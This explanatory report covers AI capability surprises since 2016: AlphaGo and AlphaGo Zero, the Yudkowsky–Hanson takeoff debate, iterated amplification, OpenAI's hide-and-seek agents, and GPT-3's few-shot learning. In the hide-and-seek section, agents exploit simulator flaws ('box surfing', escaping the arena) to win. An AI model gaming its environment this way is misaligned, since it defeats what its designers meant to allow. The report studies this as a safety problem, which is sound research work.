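# AI Capability Jumps That Surprised Alignment Researchers, and What Changed Afterward

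## What counts as a capability surprise, and how it is measured

AI alignment is research on making AI systems safe and keeping them to the goals their developers intend. Much of this work depends on guesses about the future, because someone designing a safeguard has to assume what AI systems will be able to do by the time it is ready, and what kind of system will be doing it. Several times since 2016, those assumptions have proved wrong because AI systems gained an ability sooner than people in the field had said they expected, or by a different route. The cases run from the board game Go in 2016, through the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, to the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April 2026.

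Almost every advance in AI surprised someone, and someone else saw it coming, so "capability surprise" needs a definition that two readers would apply in the same way. Here it means an AI result that a named person or group had given, in a dated record, a chance of one in ten or less of happening by the date it did. The exact cutoff is arbitrary, but without one, every forecast that turned out slightly low would count. If the record gives no number, its wording must plainly rule the result out, as "not within ten years" does and "very hard" does not.

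The definition must name who was surprised, because researchers differ in what they expect. The essay *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* claimed that, as far as its author knew, nobody had highlighted a future in which companies release ever more capable AI for profit and connect it to the internet, making the old debates about whether an AI could escape from a sealed computer largely irrelevant. A commenter then cited a 2015 paper by Sotala and Yampolskiy and a 2018 book chapter by Sotala, both of which had discussed the financial incentive for such releases. The development surprised the essay's author, but that doesn't show that it surprised the alignment community as a whole.

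People also have to be able to determine the outcome, which can depend on details of the question's rules. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) scored predictions of the best result any AI system would reach by June 30, 2023 on MATH, a set of high-school math contest problems. The answer was 69.6 percent. Soon afterward, a paper reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3 percent when it could also run computer code, and readers disagreed about whether that score was eligible. One found nothing in the question's wording that excluded it, but another pointed to a comment from early 2022 that did, because the contests ban calculators. The two scores differ by almost 15 points, which is easily enough to turn an expected result into a surprising one.

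In this report, an alignment researcher is someone whose published work is mainly about making AI systems safe or keeping them to intended goals. Alignment researchers have recorded few numerical forecasts, so other forecasters have to serve as comparison groups: machine-learning researchers at large, the crowds on forecasting websites such as Metaculus, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record on earlier questions. A miss by superforecasters is not evidence that alignment researchers missed too, but the comparison helps locate the error. If every group missed a result by about the same amount, the problem was with the technology or with forecasting in general. If only alignment researchers missed it, something was wrong with their understanding of AI.

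*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a survey in which 421 people made predictions about 2025. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10 percent chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to something as bad as extinction, a view that Epoch AI calls fairly common in AI safety circles. But most respondents were junior, and about a quarter reported no professional or academic experience in AI. Their answers are therefore only weak evidence of what alignment researchers expected.

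### Grades of evidence

The best evidence of surprise is a forecast with a probability attached, recorded before anyone could know the outcome. The next best is a dated expectation in words. For example, the 2021 paper that introduced the MATH benchmark said that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, and that if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger scale. Readers can check a statement like that against events, but they can't tell how confident its authors were. The weakest evidence is testimony after the fact. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper used nearly the same order in 2023 when they asked on the blog Planned Obsolescence whether language models had surprised the experts. They started with forecasting contests, then turned to surveys of researchers, and finally to what people had told them or said in public.

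Steinhardt reached different conclusions about AI experts from informal impressions and from formal forecasts. In 2022, his impression was that they had underestimated recent progress even more badly than generalist forecasters had. A year later, he looked at experts' formal predictions and found that they had done better than the generalists. He thought this was partly because experts who register forecasts may be the better ones, and partly because the earlier "forecasts" came from hallway conversations and had taken less effort. Casual opinions may therefore be a poor guide to what experts would predict if they thought carefully about the question.

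Testimony after the fact is also prone to hindsight bias. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how likely they had thought it was. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) measured this in *I Knew It Would Happen*. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students at two Israeli universities estimated the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later, without warning, the researchers asked the students to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three-fourths of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had (67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months). Judging by the remembered estimates, hardly any students had been very surprised by any of the outcomes.

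The existence of hindsight bias is more certain than its strength. Fischhoff (2025), in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, reports that studies have found it in a wide variety of settings, and that warning people about it makes no discernible difference. Yet FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's related 1975 experiment. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and the other two failed. Because the bias makes people overestimate how well they foresaw an event, a researcher's claim, after an AI advance, to have seen it coming is weak evidence. A claim to have been surprised is stronger evidence because it goes against the bias, although a speaker who wants governments to act on AI has a motive to exaggerate the surprise.

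Recorded forecasts are also an imperfect measure of surprise, because some forecasters may already know the answer. AI companies often have results months before they publish them. In a comment on Steinhardt's evaluation, a participant in two forecasting contests described skipping the question on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams, after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, an account of betting on the prediction market Manifold, mentions traders who instead claimed to be using inside information, one of whom reportedly lost heavily when the launch was delayed.

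The crowd looks more surprised than the full set of forecasters would have been if insiders withdraw, and less surprised if they trade on what they know. No formula corrects for this, so a fair account can only state whose forecast it was and whether they could have seen the result. The absence of a forecast from laboratory staff is not evidence of what they expected, because confidentiality would have stopped many of them from publishing one.

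### Three measures

Suppose that in January a forecaster predicts the best score on a 100-point test by the end of December, giving a 50 percent chance of 50 or more, a 10 percent chance of 65 or more, and a 5 percent chance of 72 or more. If the best score turns out to be 72, it falls at the 95th percentile of the forecast, because the forecaster put 95 percent of the probability on lower scores. Any result at or above the 90th percentile meets the one-in-ten rule. By this measure, Steinhardt's own predictions for mid-2023 held up well, with the MATH result at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th.

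The percentile at which a result falls depends on the width of the forecast as much as on its center. For MATH in 2024, Steinhardt and a panel of AI experts had almost identical medians, 80.7 and 80 percent, but their 95th percentiles were 97.5 and 95. A score of 96 would have counted as a one-in-twenty surprise for the experts but not for Steinhardt. Forecasters don't always choose the width themselves. In a comment on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), a participant complained that the contest platform, Hypermind, had capped how spread out a prediction could be. The participant thought there was perhaps a 40 percent chance that, without the cap, the MMLU result would have landed inside the forecast's 90 percent range, but that the MATH result would very likely still have fallen outside its range.

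Surprisal, a quantity from information theory, turns the probability into a size. If a forecaster gave probability *p* to a result at least this high by this date, the surprisal in bits is

surprisal = −log₂ *p*

so that each halving of the probability adds one bit. An even chance gives 1 bit, which is what a result exactly at the median scores. One chance in ten gives 3.3 bits, the threshold for a capability surprise, and the 5 percent in the example gives 4.3. Now let a second forecaster have given the same score of 72 or more a probability of 40 percent. That forecaster's surprisal is 1.3 bits, three bits lower, and the difference has a plain meaning: the second forecaster had rated the result eight times (2³) as likely, so the result favors the second forecaster's view of AI over the first's by a factor of eight.

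Hindsight bias looks large on this scale. The line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to their data implies that a student who had given an event a 20 percent chance, and later believed it had happened, would typically remember having given it about 61 percent. In memory, the surprisal falls from 2.3 bits to 0.7. Surprisal is weakest as a measure for events given very low probabilities. Few people can tell 0.1 percent from 1 percent, but a forecaster who writes the lower number gets 3.3 extra bits when the event occurs.

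"Months ahead of trend" measures how much earlier a score arrived than a line fitted to past scores would have put it, so it can be calculated without a forecaster. Suppose scores on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) have been rising by 2 points a month and were on trend at 40 in March. In August a new model scores 62. That 22-point gain would have taken eleven months at the old rate but took five, so the model is six months ahead. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, from the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, applies the same arithmetic to the history of technology, from cotton gins to ships. AI Impacts measures each jump from the previous data point and reports only those worth at least ten years of progress. It also separates out "robust" jumps, which clearly depart from an established trend, because a point that misses a line drawn through sparse or noisy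 data should not be very surprising.

Whether a model counts as a surprise depends heavily on the trend line used for comparison. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months; by February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. A model that completes tasks eight times as long as the best model could a year earlier represents three doublings. These would take 24 months at the older rate and about 14 at the newer one, so the model is a year ahead of the first trend but only about two months ahead of the second. The result also depends on which version of a model is tested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of trend in hacking, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months. That figure is for the version Anthropic gave to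 partners in April. An earlier internal version was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was only 2 to 3 months ahead, and some of the people who called Mythos unremarkable were looking at results from that earlier version.

Percentile and surprisal compare a result with a forecast, while months ahead of trend compares it with earlier progress, so a result can surprise forecasters even when it is on trend. On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, the median respondent in the 2025 survey expected a best score of 62 percent, and the result was 82 percent. Epoch AI reviewed the explanations that some respondents gave and concluded that one likely cause was a failure to extrapolate the existing trend.

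None of these measures can show how often AI surprises people if the cases come from a search for surprises. AI Impacts deliberately searched for discontinuous technologies, and warns that its collection is heavily skewed toward them as a result. Any list of AI's famous jumps has the same skew, and should be presented alongside forecasts that predicted faster progress than occurred.

### What exactly came as a surprise

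A result can surprise people by showing that a given kind of system can have an ability at all, by coming at an unexpected time, or by using an unexpected method. People can also discover that a model already in public use had an ability nobody had noticed. Most forecasting questions cover only timing, which is the easiest of these to score.

A forecast can be right about when a capability arrives and still partly wrong about how. Steinhardt had published his reasoning for MATH along with his numbers. When he reviewed them, the outcome had fallen at a reasonable percentile of his forecast, and he had named most of the sources of improvement correctly. But he had forgotten that later models would train on more data as well as being larger. He had also focused more on techniques applied when the model answers, while his best guess afterward was that some of the gain came from training on step-by-step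 solutions. Such errors can matter more for alignment research than a missed date, because a safeguard designed for one way of building AI may not work for another.

The research literature also distinguishes possibility from timing. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) separates two problems: predicting which abilities a model will develop given its size and the amount of text it is trained on, and predicting all the abilities that such models could ever develop. A trend line can help with the first problem but is not much use for the second, because nobody can draw one for a skill that nobody has thought to test.

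### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

The best-known account of why such surprises happen comes from Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, written at Anthropic. A language model learns by predicting text, and its *loss* is a measure of how badly it predicts. Loss falls with remarkable regularity as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). With computing power *C*, and the other ingredients growing in step, the relation is close to a power law,

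loss ≈ *a* · *C*^(−*b*)

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. With an exponent *b* of 0.05, say, ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and the next tenfold increase cuts it by 11 percent again. Developers can therefore estimate what a bigger model will achieve, on average, before they pay for it.

They cannot tell from the curve which tasks the bigger model will be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues give three examples from published results. OpenAI's GPT-3 got fewer than 1 percent of three-digit additions right in every version with under 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30 percent on MMLU, where guessing yields 25 percent, and the full 280-billion-parameter model reached 60 percent. In a family of Google models that write computer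 programs, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 percent when the model roughly doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

A model's average loss can improve smoothly while its skill at one task jumps, because any one task is a tiny part of what the model predicts. Suppose three-digit sums make up one word in a million of the training text. A model that goes from always wrong to always right on them improves its average loss by a few millionths, too little to see on the loss curve. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

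They also point out that because a language model accepts any text as input, its developers may not learn of a skill until somebody happens to ask for it. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that they could steer it onto any subject, which in effect gave them access to all of GPT-3. To show how a harmful skill could also appear unnoticed, the researchers asked models of increasing size to predict whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend, though they think nobody should use a language model for this. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 percent of the time, against 66 percent for COMPAS, a scoring algorithm from the US justice system. It also shared the algorithm's racial bias. When the prompt included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times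 for COMPAS.

Ganguli and colleagues conclude that companies build large models quickly because predictable loss makes them a fairly safe investment, but that it is hard to prepare for these models because their specific skills are unpredictable.

The evidence for abruptness is weaker than the evidence for the smooth curve. In the addition example, the last two models differ more than thirteenfold in size, with no results for sizes in between, and some of the suddenness may come from scoring answers as simply right or wrong. Forecasters have also done better on individual tests than the argument might suggest. In the survey for 2025, the median forecast on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. But respondents could extrapolate from earlier FrontierMath scores, and they were predicting the best result from any company,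 not the result of one planned model. The argument is strongest for skills that have no test yet. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), which surveys work on how abilities form during training, raises the possibility that researchers will find the levels of loss at which classes of ability tend to appear, so that developers would know when to start looking. That depends on whether such thresholds exist for the abilities that matter, such as strategic planning.

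### Whether the field changed, and whether it changed enough

A capability surprise may not change anyone's plans. Alignment research has grown for most of the period since 2016, so new safety work followed almost any event in those years, and timing alone doesn't show that a jump caused it. A safety agenda is a named line of research or policy work with people and money behind it. A jump shifted an agenda only if the agenda began or grew afterward and its authors cite the jump as a reason.

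Both halves of the rule are necessary. Suppose a company doubles its team for testing models' hacking skills in the summer after a startling hacking result, and its announcement mentions the result. If managers had approved the hiring the previous winter, before the result, it does not count as a shift. The rule will miss people who changed their minds and never wrote down why, but finding too little influence seems better than finding too much when it is tempting to see influence everywhere.

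A response is proportionate if its size, speed and target fit what the jump showed about risk, regardless of how much the jump surprised people. A program that masters a board game ten years early may have a very large surprisal and pose no danger in itself, in which case a modest change of research plans could be the right response. A model that helps a novice make a weapon in the month forecasters expected has a surprisal near 1 bit, but may still call for a large and fast response. Target is the easiest of the three to get wrong. If an ability went unnoticed in a released model, the right response is more thorough testing before release, and a large new program of theoretical work would not fix that problem.

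The judgment also has to be based on what people could have known at the time. Hindsight bias can lead a reader who knows the outcome to call a cautious response timid or an unneeded one foolish. Dated records help here, as they do with forecasts, because they show what evidence was available when people had to decide.

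## Go and hide-and-seek, 2016 to 2019

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones to surround territory. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 looked ahead through possible moves and scored the positions they led to. That method did not carry over to Go. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are far too many continuations to search, and nobody could write a good rule for scoring a position.

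DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, used neural networks for both jobs in its program AlphaGo. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a "policy network" on 30 million positions from human games to predict the expert's next move. It was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier system. They then improved a copy of it by having it play against past versions of itself, and used games from that stronger copy to train a "value network", which estimates who will win from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo used a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, in which the policy network suggested moves to explore, and the value network and some fast simulated games estimated how good they were.

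AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a private match in October 2015, which DeepMind announced the following January. In March 2016, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul.

### What people had expected

Silver and colleagues described the win over Fan Hui as "previously thought to be at least a decade away", and Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* also reported that many people had expected to wait another ten years. Forecasts recorded before the match were more mixed. In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, wrote that engineers could build a champion-level Go machine within ten years, and he was right. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs' ratings and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early. Rémi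 Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, guessed "maybe ten years" in 2014, adding that he did not like to make predictions. The same year, in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer thought a win over the grand masters could plausibly come soon, though he said that ten years earlier he had not expected one in his lifetime.

None of these records meets the one-in-ten rule for a capability surprise. Coulom's "maybe ten years" comes closest, but it does not rule out two. Forecasters on prediction sites were not badly wrong either. On Metaculus, the forecast that a Go program would beat a professional rose from about 30 percent to about 90 percent when news of the Fan Hui match came out. A 30 percent forecast gives a surprisal of only 1.7 bits. AlphaGo had already won in private when Adrian (2015) opened the question in December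 2015. Just before the Lee Sedol match, forecasts on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open both gave AlphaGo about a 65 percent chance of winning, while Schaeffer and the Go programmer David Fotland had told Scientific American that they expected Lee to win.

AlphaGo was close to the long-run trend. Go programs had been gaining about one handicap stone a year for decades. In June 2012 a program called Zen held an amateur rank of 5 dan on an online server, less than five stones below the best humans, so extrapolating at that rate gives superhuman play in about 2017. AlphaGo arrived roughly a year early, which is within the error of the ratings. The win looks more abrupt compared with the years just before it, when progress had slowed. DeepMind also used a lot of hardware. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.

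The evidence about alignment researchers is mostly testimony. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in 2017, "I wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and lost money betting against the speed". Hindsight bias makes such admissions less likely, but this one also supported his argument that AI could advance even faster than he had claimed. He had also misjudged AlphaGo in the other direction. Partway through the Lee Sedol match, Yudkowsky (2016) suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that superhuman play might look evenly matched to human observers until the machine won. He then added a note that AlphaGo's loss in game 4 had at least partly invalidated the post.

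### Learning without human games

The clearer break with the trend came in October 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned from the rules alone. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the two networks with one that takes a position and outputs a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of who will win.

At each turn the program simulates 1,600 continuations, using *p* to choose which moves to explore and *v* to judge the results. Promising moves attract more simulations, and the share of simulations that each move receives becomes a new set of probabilities, *π*. These usually favor better moves than *p* did, because they take account of what happens later. The program plays both sides of a game in this way until one side wins, which gives a result *z* of +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to reduce

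loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term is large when the network's prediction of the winner is wrong, and the second is large when its move probabilities differ from the search's. The last term keeps the parameters small, which discourages the network from memorizing particular games. In effect, the network learns to predict, without searching, what the search finds in 1,600 simulations. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

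The first training run started from random play and lasted about three days, in which the program played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0, running on 4 of Google's specialized chips while the older version used 48. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games. That program won by 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 straight online games against top professionals.

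| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui, October 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, March 2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 5,185 |

A player with a 200-point Elo lead wins about three games in four. At amateur level, about 230 points correspond to one rank, or roughly one handicap stone. If that conversion holds among much stronger players, which is uncertain, DeepMind's programs gained nearly nine stones in the two years after the Fan Hui match, putting them about seven years ahead of the old trend of one stone a year.

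Most of this gain did not require giving up human games. AlphaGo Master, which used essentially the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but also learned from human data, was already 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero added another 327. This fits the view in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) that the change of algorithm made the system so much more powerful. Still, human examples had clearly become unnecessary. A network that DeepMind trained on expert games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

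### Yudkowsky and Hanson on sudden takeoff

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had disagreed for years about what they called "foom", the possibility that a single AI system would rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this was likely once AI could improve itself. Hanson expected many companies to build AI gradually from many specialized parts, with no project getting far ahead.

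In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that the new result favored his side. He understood Hanson to hold that rapid gains were unlikely because an AI developer would have to acquire each field's accumulated knowledge piece by piece. AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger. He also took Hanson's view to imply that a laboratory would need components from many other firms, whereas DeepMind had simplified its system and pulled ahead of everyone. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing humans, without the kind of self-improvement Yudkowsky had thought would drive such a leap. He granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, in which a program can generate all its own experience.

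Hanson replied within days. He said the dispute was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy, and that fast progress in one narrow area had happened many times before. Computer science already had simple, general tools with superhuman performance, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another. He expected human-level AI to combine many such tools in complicated ways, as useful software usually does, so he thought finding one more was little evidence either way. The best evidence, in his view, would be how complex broadly capable systems turned out to be, and the main example so far, the human brain, was arguably very complex.

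Surprisal cannot settle this, because neither man had recorded a probability for a result like AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky had the stronger case on the narrower question of domain knowledge. DeepMind's tests found that two changes to the network's design were worth about 600 Elo points each, a large gain from architecture. Within two months of AlphaGo Zero, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reported that the same method, given only the rules, had reached superhuman play in chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) within 24 hours.

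But all three are games with exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can simulate them perfectly. Few tasks in the economy are like that. The "two years" also counts only from when programs were near professional level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* found that programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best players. Hanson was therefore right that the result was weak evidence about a whole economy, though it deserved more than the near-zero weight he gave it. A reader of the exchange suggested that a fairer test would be whether AI systems kept becoming more capable over many years without becoming more complex. AlphaGo Zero counted as one data point in favor.

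Yudkowsky later made a similar argument to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expected AI progress to be fairly smooth. Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo should have surprised him. The two eventually recorded forecasts about a mathematics olympiad, which could be scored.

### Iterated amplification

Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize a reward, but it is hard to write a reward that captures everything people care about. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, pointed out that AlphaGo Zero's moves improved because its network kept imitating the output of its own search. He proposed training systems the same way, but having them imitate a process that people would trust more than a search for high reward.

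Suppose an AI model can answer only simple questions, and someone asks whether a long contract is safe to sign. The model could first break the question into smaller ones, such as what each clause commits the signer to and whether any two clauses conflict. Further calls to the same model answer these, and one more call combines the answers. This "amplification" step should give a better answer than the model could give directly. Developers then train the model to produce that better answer in a single call, and use the improved model on harder questions. AlphaGo Zero used search as its amplification step, and its trained network was rated 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search.

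The safety argument depends on amplification preserving alignment. If the model starts out trying to do what people want, and thinking for longer doesn't change that, then repeating the cycle could produce a system that is both powerful and aligned. Christiano hoped that "thinking longer" might preserve alignment, but he did not think AlphaGo's own search would do so in the real world, where it would pursue a simple goal regardless of anything else.

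Yudkowsky objected that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned, because each part may do its small job without understanding what the whole is for. Readers of Christiano's post worried about the training step, since a network that imitates good answers could still learn something unsafe, and the precautions against this could leave it much weaker than its unsafe rivals. One reader gave only a 5 percent chance that an aligned system built this way would take at most twice as long to develop as an unrestricted one. The analogy with Go is also weak when it comes to feedback. Every game of Go ends with a winner, even if both sides play badly, so the results keep correcting the network, whereas a model that answers questions by consulting itself has no such check.

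AlphaGo Zero illustrated this agenda, but the agenda and the problem it addressed were older. DeepMind announced the program on October 18, 2017, and Christiano's post the next day presented the result as a proof of concept for an existing strategy. The post links to another he wrote in 2017, in which he put the chance that the basic approach would eventually work for a common class of AI systems at "perhaps as high as 50%". By October 20, Yudkowsky was describing AlphaGo Zero's training as "Paul-Christiano-style capability amplification", as if readers would know the term. Researchers later developed several versions of the idea, combining it with human oversight during training or with deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior. Borrowing AlphaGo Zero's training method for safety research seems a proportionate response to a program that posed no danger itself.

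### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), from OpenAI, reported that self-play could also produce behavior the designers had not thought of. Two small teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders got a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the reverse. Seekers could not move for the first 40 percent of each game. Agents got no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps. These objects are the "tools" of the title, not the browsers and code that later language models learned to use.

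Six strategies appeared in turn, each putting pressure on the other team to find an answer:

| Approximate games played | New behavior |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers push ramps against the forts and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
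| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort |
| 458 million | Hiders lock every box before building |

The figure for the last stage comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which also reports that the first four stages did not surprise the team. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders' defense against ramps to be the last stage. They did not foresee that the seekers would ride boxes, which the team called "box surfing", or that the hiders would find a defense against it.

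Box surfing worked because the simulator let an agent push itself in any direction, whether or not it was touching the ground. If the agent held on to the box beneath it, the box moved too. OpenAI said that the agents had found strategies "we did not know our environment supported", so the surprise was partly about the simulator. OpenAI recorded no forecast beforehand, so the surprisal can't be calculated, but its admission is fairly credible because it concerns its own design. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss firm Nnaisense, questioned in Quanta Magazine whether the result was surprising after AI's successes in the video games Dota and StarCraft.

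The skills also transferred poorly. When the researchers retrained the agents on five related tasks, hide-and-seek experience helped on three, but only slightly. Agents that had built shelters during the game learned a separate shelter-building task somewhat more slowly than agents starting from scratch.

Baker and colleagues listed box surfing both as one of the six strategies and as an example of agents exploiting inaccuracies in the environment, and this double listing is what makes it interesting for safety research. Other exploits included hiders running out of the arena behind boxes. Box surfing was not caused by a faulty reward, since the seekers were finding hiders as intended. The designers had specified the right goal, but they could not tell from it how agents would reach it. Whether a method counted as ingenuity or cheating depended on what the designers had meant to allow.

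Baker and colleagues called for ways to build environments without such unwanted behavior. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that had already described how systems can exploit flaws in their objectives, and a 2018 collection of similar anecdotes from simulated evolution. Work on reward specification was therefore under way at least three years before the experiment, which added a vivid example and may have prompted more of it.

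## Few-shot learning in GPT-3, 2020

AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents each mastered the one game they were trained on. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, was trained only to predict text, mostly from the internet, but it could translate, answer trivia questions and add numbers if the user showed it a few examples first.

### Learning from the prompt

Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a language model for each new task. They started with a model that had already learned to predict text, collected a new dataset of thousands of labeled examples, and trained the model further on it, which changed the model's parameters.

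In few-shot learning, the user puts the examples in the prompt instead. A prompt for translation might read:

```
Translate English to French.
cheese = fromage
window = fenêtre
bread =
```

The most likely continuation is "pain", so a model that predicts text well enough will give the translation. Its parameters don't change, and it retains nothing from the examples afterward. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called a test few-shot if the prompt held as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. A one-shot prompt has one example, and a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction. The general term is in-context learning. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also applies it to chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples include intermediate steps.

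OpenAI gave GPT-3 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable earlier model and over 100 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, but kept almost the same design. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models on the same amount of text to see what size alone contributed. In the arithmetic tests, each model got 2,000 problems of each type, and only exact answers counted. These are the percentages of two-digit additions that the larger models got right:

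| Parameters | No examples | One example | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.1 | 12.1 | 8.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 2.5 | 19.6 | 11.9 |
| 13 billion | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100 |

Given 50 examples of two-digit addition in the prompt, every GPT-3 model with up to 6.7 billion parameters answered fewer than 20 percent of new problems correctly. The 13-billion-parameter model got more than half right, and the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, got them all right. The largest model did much worse on harder problems, correctly answering about 25 percent of four-digit additions and 29 percent of two-digit multiplications.

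To check whether GPT-3 had memorized the answers, the team searched its training data for 2,000 three-digit addition problems from the test and found only 17. The model often made errors by failing to carry a 1, and the team took this as a sign that it was calculating. Some readers doubted this, since a model that had memorized single-digit sums and applied them column by column would make the same mistake, and the search would have missed sums written in other ways, such as in a list of calories.

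GPT-3's results on standard benchmarks varied widely. It scored 71.2 percent on the trivia test TriviaQA, compared with 68.0 for the best fine-tuned system, which could also look up documents. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4 percent, up from a previous best of 68.0. But it averaged only 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, compared with 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. On one of those tasks, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than guessing. GPT-3 also wrote short news articles that people could barely tell from human ones. They were right 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

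### Who had expected it

The nearest thing to a forecast was OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in January 2020 by Jared Kaplan and nine colleagues. It reported that a model's loss follows a power law in computing power, data and parameters. All ten also worked on GPT-3, whose loss stayed close to that power law over a further hundredfold increase in computing power. They had warned that smooth gains in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", but they did not say which changes to expect.

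The scaling laws were also partly wrong about how to build such models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) recounts that later researchers found Kaplan and colleagues had misestimated the exponents, partly because they used small models. Developers following their advice would add too little data as their models grew. A 2022 DeepMind study found that data and parameters should grow at the same rate.

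GPT-2 had shown a hint of few-shot learning in 2019. If a user added "TL;DR" after an article, it would attempt a summary. But it was bad at most such tasks, and correctly answered only 4 percent of the questions in Google's Natural Questions test. Brown and colleagues argued that this skill might improve with size as steadily as loss had, because it depends on absorbing many tasks during training. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 reached 29.9 percent on the same test.

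At least one group of language researchers outside OpenAI had published the opposite expectation. In April 2020, Bisk and colleagues noted that doubling the size of a model had recently gained only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, and concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". A month later, GPT-3 beat the LAMBADA record by 18 points. However, Bisk and colleagues were writing about where research should go, and did not rule out a particular score.

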